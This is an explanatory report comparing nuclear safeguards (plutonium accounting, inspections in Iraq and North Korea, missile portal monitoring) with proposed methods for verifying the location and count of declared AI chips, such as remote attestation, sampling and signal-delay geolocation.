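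The delay was much longer than the IAEA's goals of one month for separated plutonium and three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel. Euratom, the European body responsible for safeguards at THORP, had access to BNFL's accounts and apparently ran its own statistical tests on process data, but Lyman found no indication that its inspectors noticed the leak any sooner.

An audit published in February 2005 had reported a MUF of 29.6 kg of plutonium at Sellafield. Kuperman and colleagues attribute that figure to the site's mixed-oxide fuel factory, which is separate from the plant that leaked.

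### More frequent balances and closer monitoring

Specialists who design safeguards agree that annual accounting is not enough. Ehinger and Johnson write that everyone involved had always recognised that the available measurements were not sensitive enough to detect the loss of a significant quantity at a commercial plant. Their solution is to add other checks, including more frequent balances.

In near-real-time accountancy, the operator keeps a detailed, up-to-date record of where the material is and how uncertain each measurement is. Inspectors can then close a balance without waiting for the annual stocktaking. Less plutonium passes through the plant between balances, so they can detect smaller losses. In ten days, the imaginary plant processes about 220 kg. If an error of 1% in that amount were the only uncertainty, the smallest loss they could detect would be about 7 kg, just under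 one significant quantity.

The main difficulty is measuring the plutonium inside a plant that is still running. If the equipment held 200 kg at both the start and the end of the ten days, and the operator could measure each amount to within 2%, σMUF would be about 6 kg and the detectable loss would rise to 20 kg. That is still far less than 263 kg, and inspectors would find out about the loss within days.

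Frequent balances are less effective against someone who removes a little at a time. Taking 8 kg over a year requires removing only about 0.2 kg every ten days. Inspectors can add up the balances to look for a trend, but a constant 1% error in the input tank also adds up and is back to 80 kg by the end of the year. More tests also cause more false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate per balance, an honest plant that closed 36 balances a year would average nearly two false alarms.

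The reprocessing plant at Tokai introduced near-real-time accountancy in 1991, after specialists had studied it there since 1978. Inspectors evaluated material unaccounted for (MUF) monthly, but the operator's lack of reliable figures for its own measurement errors was a major problem. Recording the whole inventory at one moment was also difficult because liquid was still flowing.

The equipment at Rokkasho cannot take samples from many tanks at once, so the inspectors planned smaller checks about every ten days, when most of the plutonium would be in tanks they could measure. The operator built scale models of the separation columns and the evaporator to work out how much plutonium each would contain during operation.

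Inspectors also watch how the plant runs. Rokkasho has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. If solution leaves one tank, the same amount should arrive in the next. A diverter would have to falsify the records of several instruments so that they still agreed with each other. Inspectors at Karlsruhe used an early version of this method, copying readings by hand from the charts of 25 tanks, and it helped them resolve discrepancies several times. Short-notice visits and random samples provide further checks. These measures are meant to show that the plant is operating as declared, and they can reveal an unexplained transfer even when it is too small to affect MUF noticeably.

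### What the critics dispute

Kuperman and colleagues agree that seals and cameras are useful but deny that they can replace better accounting, because many of the pipes, valves and pumps in a reprocessing plant cannot be monitored this way. They are also sceptical of near-real-time accountancy. A full stocktaking takes about a week, so frequent balances must rely on measurements of material in process. One system at Rokkasho that measures relatively pure plutonium and uranium mixtures reportedly had a total uncertainty of 6%.

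The critics also had a practical example in THORP. In 2001, BNFL and Euratom officials described near-real-time accountancy at the plant as "fully operational". After the leak, BNFL's review stated that the accounting system was not designed to track material on that timescale. Lyman concluded that the earlier claim had been a bluff. The leak is good evidence that the system did not work as the officials had described, but it doesn't show how well a system with more independent monitoring would perform.

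The IAEA gave 1% as its expected error for reprocessing in 1990, 2001 and 2022, but that figure dates from the 1970s and is not a record of what plants achieve now. It is therefore weak evidence for Lyman's further argument, based on the 1990 and 2001 figures, that measurements had hardly improved. Even with better measurements, though, the annual balance could miss large losses. According to Kuperman and colleagues, Johnson acknowledged in 2006 that even an error of 0.7–0.8% at Rokkasho would leave the system far from the goal of detecting one significant quantity. At 0.7%, the detectable loss would still be about 184 kg.

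The two sides also disagree about the laboratory at Rokkasho. Kuperman and colleagues object that the IAEA has to share it with the plant's operator, which could allow tampering. Ehinger and Johnson say it is shared with the Japanese state, and argue that testing samples on site gives inspectors better control over them and makes tampering less likely.

The team that developed Rokkasho's safeguards attributed their success mainly to open cooperation between the IAEA, Japan and the operator. Lyman responds with the critics' most important objection, that safeguards matter most in a state that does not cooperate, and he expects even an advanced system to fail there. This is a serious limitation because monitoring depends on access to design information, well-placed instruments and prompt explanations of anomalies. Both assessments predate Rokkasho's commercial operation, which the operator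 was planning in 2014 to begin in 2016. They cover the system's design and early results, and do not show how it performs with a full year's plutonium passing through it.

### How a gain can hide a loss

MUF is a net figure, so an unrecorded gain can cancel out a loss of the same size. A plant might have 40 kg of plutonium stuck in its pipes that it has already reported as MUF. If workers later wash it out and add it to the closing inventory, MUF for that year should be −40 kg, but it will be zero if someone steals 40 kg in the same year.

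Inspectors may notice this if they add up MUF over several years. If nothing was stolen, the original +40 kg and the later −40 kg cancel, whereas after a theft the running total stays at +40 kg. But 40 kg would not stand out at a plant with a yearly σMUF of 80 kg.

A diverter can also falsify records to offset the missing material. If an operator overstates the plutonium in its waste by 20 kg, the book inventory falls by 20 kg, and the operator can remove that amount from the process without changing MUF. Waste is a convenient place for a false entry because even honest estimates of its plutonium content are very uncertain. The IAEA calls entries that can be used this way "MUF tuners" and looks for unusual trends in them. Inspectors also measure samples of the material and calculate their own estimate of MUF from the results.

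The gain can also come from outside the declared stock. An operator could secretly dissolve undeclared fuel containing 20 kg of plutonium and remove 20 kg without recording either step, and the declared material would still balance. To detect this, inspectors have to monitor what enters and leaves the plant as well as check the sums. At Rokkasho, cameras and radiation detectors track the fuel from the storage pond to the machines that chop it up, which makes it harder to add an unrecorded assembly.

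## How inspectors test whether a state has declared all its nuclear material

A stock of plutonium that never enters a declared building has no effect on the accounts. Every book inventory goes back to the initial report, and the state writes that report itself:

book inventory today = initial report + all receipts since − all removals since

If the state leaves 20 kg of plutonium out of that report and keeps it in a secret building, every later balance omits it too, so material unaccounted for (MUF) doesn't change.

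The IAEA faced this problem twice in little more than a year, first in Iraq and then in North Korea.

### Iraq, 1991

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969. Before the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) puts these areas at little more than a quarter of the site. Leslie Thorne, who led one of the later inspection teams, writes that the press had speculated for years about secret work in Iraq, but no hard information was available.

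After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material and related equipment. The Council also authorised the IAEA to inspect any known or suspected nuclear site, which went far beyond an ordinary safeguards agreement. Iraq first denied having any weapons-usable material. Its second declaration, on 27 April, listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha but, according to the Federation of American Scientists, left out the main enrichment and weapons facilities.

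The first inspection team arrived in May and split into two groups. One group looked for the nuclear fuel that had been under safeguards before the war and quickly found most of it. Iraqi staff had moved the irradiated highly enriched uranium out of Tuwaitha at the height of the bombing and buried it in farmland, and they readily showed inspectors the pits. The other group searched the site and found buildings stripped of equipment, burned records, and signs that someone had done further damage to some buildings after the bombing. At Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made transformers, the inspectors noticed a huge power supply that did not fit that explanation.

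Immediately after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. These turned out to be magnets for calutrons, which use magnetic fields to separate uranium isotopes. A second team tracked the magnets to a military camp, but guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and the equipment was gone when they got in. The team then went to another camp without warning. While guards refused them entry, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others chased it by car and found nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment, some of it uncovered.

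On 7 July, Iraq admitted working on three methods of enrichment and on plutonium separation. It also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA, or almost 40 significant quantities at 10 tonnes each. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimated that the whole programme was worth perhaps $5–10 billion and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. They judged that the calutron factory had put Iraq 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb.

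Iraq's accounts for its declared fuel had been broadly right, and it had been helpful about that fuel even while hiding the calutrons. Its cooperation on declared material was therefore poor evidence that it had declared everything. At a 1991 IAEA meeting, Australia's delegate cited evidence that Iraq had also secretly produced and separated plutonium in safeguarded facilities. The amount was only about six grams, but inspectors had missed it in buildings they visited, which showed that undeclared activity can take place at declared sites.

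The IAEA later concluded that it had accounted for all the nuclear material significant to Iraq's weapons programme, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. By then the agency had carried out years of inspections under the Security Council's special powers.

### North Korea, 1992

In North Korea, the evidence came from the declared material itself. The country's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992. It submitted its initial report on 4 May, and inspectors began work that month. At the Radiochemical Laboratory, a nearly completed reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, North Korean officials presented some plutonium and the waste solutions left from separating it. They said both came from a single reprocessing campaign in 1990. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994) gives the declared amount as about 100 grams, from damaged fuel rods.

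The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of heavier isotopes in its plutonium. The waste from reprocessing contains other products of the same irradiation. If plutonium and waste come from the same batch of fuel, measurements of the two should agree with each other and with the reactor's records. Chemists can also estimate when a plant separated the plutonium. Plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the existing americium, so the amount that has built up since then indicates the date.

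By July, the results did not fit North Korea's account. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) says that the plutonium matched neither the declared history of the fuel nor the waste. According to *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019), isotopic analysis indicated three reprocessing campaigns instead of one.

A few samples can show that there was another batch but not how large it was. To find out, the IAEA wanted to examine more of the waste. In September, North Korea let officials see the visible part of a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that the building also had an underground level. The IAEA asked to return and take samples there, and to visit a second suspected waste site nearby. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and objecting to the IAEA's use of information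 from a third party. The agency replied that military sites were not exempt from inspection.

In January 1993, IAEA officials told North Korea that they could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms". The agency formally requested access to both sites in February. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the NPT. On 1 April, the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted.

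The uncertainty covered enough plutonium for a bomb. A full core of the reactor at Yongbyon contained about 8 kg of plutonium, or one significant quantity. *North Korean Plutonium Production* estimated that the country might already have separated 6–13 kg. The Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock, Mid-2005* later called about 10 kg a reasonable upper limit, and noted that even the worst-case estimates behind it remained controversial.

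Inspectors can discover that a declaration is incomplete by testing the declared plutonium, because it retains physical evidence of how and when it was made. Examining an AI chip, however, would reveal little about whether its owner has others, apart from any clue in the serial number.

### Wider declarations under the Additional Protocol

The IAEA already had a legal right to ask for a special inspection, but its agreement with North Korea allowed access to additional locations only with North Korea's consent. The IAEA's Board could declare access essential and urgent, as it did in February 1993, but it had no way to force North Korea to let inspectors in.

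In 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. It requires the state to describe its uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle, every building on a nuclear site, factories that make items such as centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site where they are already working. Under these rules, Iraq would have had to describe the buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors never entered.

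The protocol relies mainly on documents that the state supplies, so a state can still lie. But it makes lying harder, because a false description of a building or factory has to match what inspectors see, satellite photographs and suppliers' reports. A state also has to accept the protocol first. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) confirms that the agency uses these measures only in states where a protocol is in force.

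### Dust, photographs and sales records

Since the mid-1990s, inspectors have also wiped surfaces with cotton cloths to collect dust. Laboratories search the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium and measure their isotopes. If a plant declares that it makes only low-enriched uranium, a particle of highly enriched uranium gives inspectors a reason to ask questions. Such particles are small enough to spread through a building and are hard to remove completely.

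Accidental contamination at an American laboratory shows how well such traces survive. Reid, Morgan and colleagues (1999), in *Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Development Report*, tested graphite that had been stored at Hanford, a former plutonium production site. Two of the three types of graphite contained uranium that had been in a reactor, although the graphite itself never had. Some samples contained only a few parts per trillion. The researchers traced the contamination to work with uranium next to the storage area, and found that machining the surfaces had not removed all of it. Environmental sampling can detect very small traces, but a particle may have come from a neighboring building. Sampling also doesn't show how much material was present, and someone has to visit the site to take the sample.

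Satellite images let the IAEA look at places it cannot visit, but they show only what is visible from above, such as new buildings, power lines, cooling equipment and disturbed ground. The photographs of Iraqis digging up magnets were decisive because inspectors could follow them up on the ground. Images are less useful when a building looks ordinary or the important part is underground, as at Yongbyon.

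Inspectors can use trade data to look for undeclared material because a buyer cannot destroy the seller's records. States report imports and exports of nuclear material, and the IAEA compares the two sides of each transaction. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a voluntary scheme through which states can also report shipping routes, trade in uranium ore concentrate, and transfers too small for compulsory reporting. Sellers' records could have revealed the part of Iraq's hidden uranium that came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. Iraq extracted the rest from its own ores while making phosphate fertiliser, so there was no foreign seller to report it.

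### Judging the state as a whole

The IAEA combines these sources when it evaluates a state. Krawec sorts the agency's information into three streams: what the state reports, what inspectors find, and everything else, including news, scientific papers and information from other governments. An internal database collects public material twice a day, and analysts check the entries for the countries assigned to them. They look for contradictions between the streams, such as a research paper on a process the state has not declared.

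For states with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA has three general objectives: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Material accounting mainly serves the first. For the third, analysts work out the routes the state could use to obtain weapons material and look for signs of each step. A secret plutonium programme, for example, would need uranium, a reactor and a reprocessing plant, so the IAEA has several chances to find it.

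Some member states had questions about this approach when the IAEA presented it in 2013. The agency responded that it would use uniform procedures, would not discriminate between states with the same type of agreement, and would keep material accounting at the core of its work. A fixed schedule of inspections treats similar facilities alike, but a state planning to cheat can predict it. Tailoring the approach to each state makes it less predictable but gives the agency more room for judgement that outsiders cannot easily check.

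The IAEA says it aims for credible assurance because absolute assurance is impossible. Finding no sign of a secret plant is stronger evidence that none exists when inspectors have good access and a plant would be hard to hide, but it is never proof.

Krawec considers how each tool might apply to AI. She rates a public database of open-source information as highly feasible, because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. She rates compulsory inventories of data-centre hardware as much less feasible for now, because no international body has the power to demand them. These ratings concern how easily someone could set up each tool, not how well it would detect hidden chips.

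### Working out how much plutonium a reactor has made

Inspectors can also estimate how much plutonium a state has produced and compare the result with its declaration. If a state's reactors made 60 kg and it can account for only 50 kg in stocks, weapons, waste and known losses, the remaining 10 kg needs an explanation. This work, called nuclear archaeology, is especially useful for a state that made plutonium for years before inspectors arrived.

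The simplest estimate of how much plutonium a reactor has made uses its power history. Splitting atoms releases heat and the neutrons that create plutonium, so a reactor that has produced more heat has generally made more plutonium. Kang (2011), in *Using the Graphite Isotope Ratio Method to Verify the DPRK's Plutonium-Production Declaration*, considered the Yongbyon reactor with 50 tonnes of uranium and an average output of 1,100 megawatt-days of heat per tonne, or 55,000 megawatt-days in total. A detailed model of the reactor gave 42.39 kg of plutonium, or about 0.77 grams per megawatt-day.

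At that rate, the reactor would make about 4 kg a year if it ran at 20 megawatts 70% of the time. An operator who falsely claimed it had been shut down for two years could conceal about 8 kg. This estimate can be unreliable because the operator usually supplies the power records.

The graphite isotope ratio method provides a more independent check. Some reactors, including the one at Yongbyon, use blocks of graphite to slow their neutrons. Operators replace the fuel, but the graphite stays in place throughout the reactor's life. It contains traces of boron, which in nature has about one atom of boron-10 for every four of boron-11. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons much more readily and turns into other elements, so the ratio falls as the reactor runs. In simplified form:

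R = R₀ × e^(−σΦ)

Here R₀ is the natural ratio of boron-10 to boron-11, about 0.248, and R is the ratio in the sample. Φ is the fluence, the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre, and σ measures how readily boron-10 absorbs them. Because R₀ is known, inspectors can calculate the fluence without knowing how much boron the graphite originally contained.

The procedure has four steps:

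1. A machine cuts small plugs of graphite, about 1 cm wide and 2 cm long, from known positions in the core.
2. A laboratory measures the isotope ratio in each plug.
3. A computer model converts each ratio into the amount of plutonium made in the fuel nearby.
4. Analysts fit a three-dimensional map to these local figures and add up the plutonium across the core.

The samples have to come from many positions because the neutrons are concentrated in the middle. In one column of Kang's simulated core, the ratio was about 0.051 at the bottom and 0.003 near the centre. From 200 simulated sampling points, Kang estimated a total of 42.84 kg, 1.1% more than the detailed model's figure. But that model also supplied the simulated samples, so the result was not tested against real graphite.

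A better test took place at Trawsfynydd, a power station in Wales. According to *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer* (Gesh, 2004), researchers took samples from 90 locations and estimated the amount of plutonium without knowing the operator's figure. They used titanium instead of boron because it works better in reactors with a high fluence. Their estimate agreed with the operator's figure within the stated uncertainty.

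Jung and Göttsche (2022), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Plutonium Production Estimates Based on the Isotope Ratio Method*, cite an earlier uncertainty of 1.6% for a typical graphite reactor. For Kang's 42 kg, that would be about 0.7 kg. They show that it can be much larger when inspectors know little about how the operator ran the reactor. The most important unknown in several of their cases was burnup, the energy that each kilogram of fuel produced before its removal. Their table of hypothetical measurements includes two cases for Yongbyon and two for a CANDU reactor:

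| Reactor | Assumed burnup range (megawatt-days per kg) | Estimated plutonium | Width of the range in significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yongbyon | 0.3–0.5 | 57–62 kg | 0.6 |
| Yongbyon | 0.2–1.3 | 51–62 kg | 1.4 |
| CANDU | 0.5–0.8 | 8,879–10,184 kg | 163 |
| CANDU | 0.2–1.5 | 8,415–10,334 kg | 240 |

With good burnup information, the uncertainty at Yongbyon is less than one bomb's worth. The uncertainty for the larger reactor is more than a hundred times greater in either case. Jung and Göttsche included only some of the possible errors and used a simplified model, so the real uncertainty could be larger.

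The method works only at reactors that inspectors can enter, and it works best for a small programme. It can't locate missing plutonium or reveal anything about a secret reactor. A reactor that also made tritium, a form of hydrogen used in weapons, is harder to analyse because making tritium uses neutrons too.

Enriched uranium is even harder to verify, because enrichment doesn't leave the same evidence in a reactor core. One proposal relies on isotope ratios in an enrichment plant's waste, but a state could hide some of the waste containers. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) proposes measuring radiation damage in the plant's plastic gaskets instead. It cites an uncertainty of 120 tonnes either way in past production, equivalent to about 5,000 weapons.

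### Counting missiles at the factory gate

Missiles are a closer precedent than plutonium for counting AI chips, because each one is a separate object made in a factory. The United States and the Soviet Union began monitoring each other's missile production under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which took effect in June 1988. The treaty banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. START, the strategic arms treaty they signed in 1991, limited longer-range weapons.

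Under START and its successor, New START, the two sides exchanged lists of their missiles and where they kept them, and reported changes. START also required a unique identifier on each intercontinental missile for a mobile launcher. New START extended identifiers to other long-range missiles and to heavy bombers. At a base, inspectors could count the missiles and compare identifiers with the list. That made it harder to pass off one missile as several by moving it, or to replace a missing missile with another. But a missile in an undeclared warehouse would not be on the base's list, and inspectors would not visit the warehouse.

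The INF Treaty addressed new production by letting each side station up to 30 inspectors permanently at one of the other's factories. As FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes, Soviet inspectors went to a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah, and American inspectors went to a factory at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, that had assembled the SS-20, one of the banned missiles. Inspectors at Votkinsk could patrol the perimeter and watch the exits continuously.

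At Magna, the Soviet inspectors checked every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile and did not need to examine the rest, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. Votkinsk was more difficult because the factory could still legally make larger missiles, and inspectors had to distinguish these from SS-20s inside closed railcars. The Americans installed an X-ray system called CargoScan to do this. The Soviets objected to parts of how it would operate, and the two governments negotiated changes before it came into use in March 1990, nearly two years after the treaty took effect. INF monitoring at both factories ended in May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). START had its own provisions for monitoring at two former Soviet sites and one American site.

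Inspectors who monitor a factory gate can check whether a state's list of missiles is complete in a way that inspectors at a base cannot. Suppose a state declares 400 missiles when monitoring begins but has hidden another 50. Over the next ten years, inspectors record 300 new missiles leaving its only missile factory and watch the state destroy 200 old ones. The state should now have 500 declared missiles. If its list contains only 480, it has to explain the other 20. Inspectors who visited only the bases could find every entry on the list correct and would have no independent reason to expect more than 480.

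Inspectors at the gate still can't detect the 50 missiles the state hid at the start, but they can keep that number from growing unnoticed, provided there is no secret factory and no way to get a missile out without passing them. The INF Treaty also banned flight tests of the prohibited missiles, so a state would have had less and less reason to trust any it had hidden. Hidden AI chips wouldn't have this problem, because their owner could test them indoors at any time.

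## Identifying declared AI chips and checking where they are

Suppose a state declares that one of its data centres holds 100,000 AI chips and gives inspectors a list of serial numbers. The inspectors can query a working chip over a network, whereas with spent fuel they would look for a blue glow. How far they can rely on the chip's response depends on where its identity is stored and how easily someone could transfer that identity to another device.

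### From the printed label to the private key

The simplest identifier is a printed label on a server or on one of its modules. Anyone can copy a label, and a label on the server's case stays the same when a technician removes the modules. Inspectors who read only the case label could count eight accelerators in a server that no longer contains any.

A module also has a serial number in its firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the device. Staff can read thousands of these numbers over the data centre's network without opening a server. But the number is usually stored in memory on the circuit board, where someone with the right tools can rewrite it. The operator also controls the software that reports it.

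A manufacturer can tie an identifying number more closely to a chip by blowing microscopic fuses inside the die. The pattern of blown fuses is permanent and stays with the die even if someone moves it to another board. The number isn't secret, though, so an operator who has read it can program another device to send it.

A private key avoids this problem. It is a long secret number that the chip uses to sign messages but never sends out. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one. Nvidia's confidential-computing system, which protects data while a chip is processing it, already relies on what *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls a "hardware-fused device identity". According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), which cites The Register, every Nvidia data-centre accelerator receives a digital certificate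 during manufacture.

| Identifier | What it is bound to | How someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Printed label | The server's case or the module | Copy the label, or swap the parts behind it |
| Serial number in firmware | Memory on the module | Rewrite the memory, or alter the software that reads it |
| Number fused into the silicon | The die | Send the same number from another device |
| Private key | The die, as long as the key stays secret | Extract the key and use it in another device |

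### What a reply from the chip proves

Remote attestation is a cryptographic reply by which a chip proves its identity, and sometimes its state, to a distant server. It has three steps:

1. The server sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip combines this number with measurements of its firmware and configuration, and signs the result with its private key.
3. The server checks the signature with the public key and uses the manufacturer's certificate to confirm which chip the key belongs to.

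The random number prevents the operator from recording one reply and sending it again later. A signed reply therefore shows that a device holding that chip's key was switched on and responded to a new request, while reading a label shows only that the label is there. Eight replies signed with eight different keys are much better evidence of eight accelerators than a sticker on the server.

The inspectors still have to trust the manufacturer. If Nvidia put the same key in two devices, one could stay in the declared hall and pass the inspectors' checks while the other was used somewhere else. In an agreement between the United States and China, the American government would have to convince China that Nvidia had not done this.

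A state could also try to extract the key from a chip it owns. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that Nvidia did not design its confidential-computing system to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access. They suggest an attacker might extract a key with a focused ion beam, which can cut into a chip's tiny structures, or with a laser scanning microscope. They don't report that anyone has done so with an Nvidia accelerator. If such an attack worked, a cheap computer holding the extracted key could stand in for the real chip, much as a dummy could stand in for a fuel assembly.

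### Sampling a list of 100,000 chips

Inspectors can apply the IAEA's sampling formula to chips without changing it. With 100,000 chips on the list and a 5% accepted chance of missing the problem, the formula gives:

| Listed chips that are absent | Random checks for a 95% chance of drawing at least one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 2,952 |
| 10 | 25,887 |

Sampling works far better for AI chips than for large fuel assemblies, because two assemblies hold enough plutonium for a bomb, while ten chips fill little more than one server. If only losses of 1,000 chips or more matter, a small team could check enough chips in a short visit.

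These figures assume that inspectors can draw and test any chip on the list. An operator might say that some chips are busy with a customer's work or are in a tenant's locked cage. Suppose the inspectors agree to leave out 5,000 chips for such reasons, and all 1,000 absent chips are among them. They could then test all of the other 95,000 and find nothing wrong.

With remote attestation, a server could query all 100,000 chips, so there would be no need to sample. Random physical checks would still be useful for finding decoys. If 1,000 of the replies came from computers with stolen keys, inspectors who opened the servers at 300 randomly chosen positions would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided they could tell a decoy from a real accelerator. Like the fuel inspectors, they would learn nothing about chips that the state had not declared.

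### Inspectors in the hall or reports from the chip

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe two ways to keep track of chips that a state has declared. In the low-tech approach, international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips against a registry and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Governments could start immediately because this needs no new technology, but they would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings.

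In the high-tech approach, the chips report their location to a remote server. Scher and Thiergart suggest building this function into new chips or adding a second processor next to existing ones. Nobody has to enter the building, and the report may reveal only roughly where the chip is. The main weakness is again the private key, because someone who extracted it could report a false location.

Both approaches first establish where the chips are at one moment, then try to preserve that knowledge, as inspectors do at a fuel pond. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They argue that a hidden site may be hard to detect, and that advances in distributed training will let many smaller sites work as one. The supply chain for chips is also narrow enough to monitor.

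The two methods work better together. Ansari argues that hardware for verifying agreements should make tampering evident, as IAEA safeguards do, but need not prevent it. But a remote server can't detect a drilled package or a broken seal, so somebody has to inspect at least some of the chips in person. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, proposes a similar combination for American export controls, with cheap remote checks for most chips and a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. Video costs less than a visit, but the operator could stage the scene or use AI to generate the footage.

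Avellar's proposals are meant for use within about a year, against smugglers and dishonest buyers. Scher and Thiergart assume that the opponent is a state that has the resources to attack thousands of chips in a laboratory. A remote check that is good enough for export control could therefore fail under a treaty.

### Measuring distance with a signal

GPS can't reliably locate an AI chip inside a data centre because the signals are too weak to get through the walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The usual proposal is to measure how long the chip takes to reply to a message. In its early report *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the think tank IAPS (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) judged this the most promising approach.

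A landmark server, meaning a trusted server at a known place, sends the random number and starts a clock. It stops the clock when the signed reply arrives. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can't be farther away than

distance = c × t ÷ 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, and t is the time for the round trip. Each millisecond of delay allows at most 150 km.

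Suppose a chip is declared to be in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore receives the chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request. The chip is within 600 km of the server, so it can't be on the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 km away. It is probably much closer than 600 km, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Using several landmark servers narrows the area further, because the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each one.

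An operator can make a chip look farther from a landmark server by delaying its reply, but can't make it look nearer, because the reply can't travel faster than light. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* warns that people can evade methods that use delays to estimate where an internet address is. Extra delay can shift such an estimate, but the chip must still be within the maximum distance that the reply time allows. To fake a nearer location, an operator needs a device near the landmark server that can answer with the chip's key.

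The best published figure for accuracy is about 20 miles at best, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports this figure, citing Tech Times. Light covers 20 miles and back in about a fifth of a millisecond, so even a small network delay matters at this scale. CSET's Kyle Miller and Jacob Feldgoise also wrote about the method for IEEE Spectrum. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which draws on the IEEE Spectrum report, compares the method to Apple's Find My service.

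Comparing the method to finding lost headphones makes it sound more precise than it is. Someone looking for headphones wants to know which room they are in, but this method only places a chip within a 20-mile circle, which can contain many data centres. That may be enough for an export official who only needs to know whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not for an inspector who has to confirm that 100,000 chips are in one named hall. The state could move 10,000 of them to an undeclared building ten miles away without changing the result. The signal also can't show who is using the chip, which may be rented over the internet by a customer in another country.

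### When a chip does not reply

A chip can respond to a check only when it has power, a network connection and working circuits. Spares in a warehouse, broken chips and smuggled chips in crates can't respond. Avellar notes that checks based on signal delay give little information during shipping and storage, before the chips are installed. Chips are also easy to move at those times.

Suppose 2% of the 100,000 declared chips are out of service for legitimate reasons. A random sample of 300 will contain an average of six chips that don't respond. If another 1,000 chips are missing, the average rises to nine. A site with no missing chips could easily have nine unresponsive chips in the sample by chance, so inspectors would learn little from the number alone. They would have to find out what had happened to each unresponsive chip.

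The inspectors could do better by remotely querying every chip on the list. About 97,000 chips would reply and 3,000 would not. If the operator said that all 3,000 were in storage or awaiting repair, the inspectors could pick some at random and ask to see them. One in three would be missing, so fewer than ten picks would give the inspectors a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If the replies were genuine, the inspectors would only need to sample from 3,000 chips instead of 100,000.

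Inspectors can identify a spare chip by its signature once someone plugs it in. If a broken chip can't sign anything, they have to rely on its label and serial number, which are the weakest identifiers. An operator who wanted to hide a working chip could present a broken one with a copied label in its place.

### Fingerprints for H200s

Tee and Happel tried to identify chips without a stored key. No two chips are made exactly alike, and the small differences affect the timing of their circuits. Their test program makes the many processing units on an accelerator race to add one to a shared counter repeatedly. Each unit records the number it reads, and together these readings form the chip's fingerprint.

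A single fingerprint would be no better than a serial number, because an operator could record it and send it again. The program therefore starts from a number called a seed, which changes the delays in the race and therefore the fingerprint. Before a chip goes on sale, the manufacturer or regulator would record its fingerprints for many seeds. The verifier would later choose an unused seed, compare the new fingerprint with the record, and time the reply to set an upper limit on how far away the chip could be.

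The researchers rented 24 Nvidia H200s, the successor to the H100, through a cloud service. They ran the program ten times on each chip for each of two seeds, 480 runs in total. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to match the other two to it. They identified the right chip from a single run 98.8% of the time. When they used the better match from a pair of runs, they identified the right chip every time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

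This result is promising, but it comes from very few chips. An operator with 100,000 accelerators in a hall would have far more chances to find one that happened to resemble a missing chip. Tee and Happel say that larger numbers would probably require more fingerprints per chip. They also have not yet shown whether a fingerprint survives transport, temperature changes and years of use, or whether an attacker could simulate a chip well enough to predict its fingerprint.

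Timing is a further difficulty because each run took about 2.9 seconds, far longer than a signal spends travelling. An operator who ran the program 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds. Even over optical fibre, that would let him move the chip about 2,900 km farther away without the reply arriving late. Tee and Happel recognise that an attacker might speed up the program or overclock the chip, and they call for repeated attempts to break the method before anyone relies on it.

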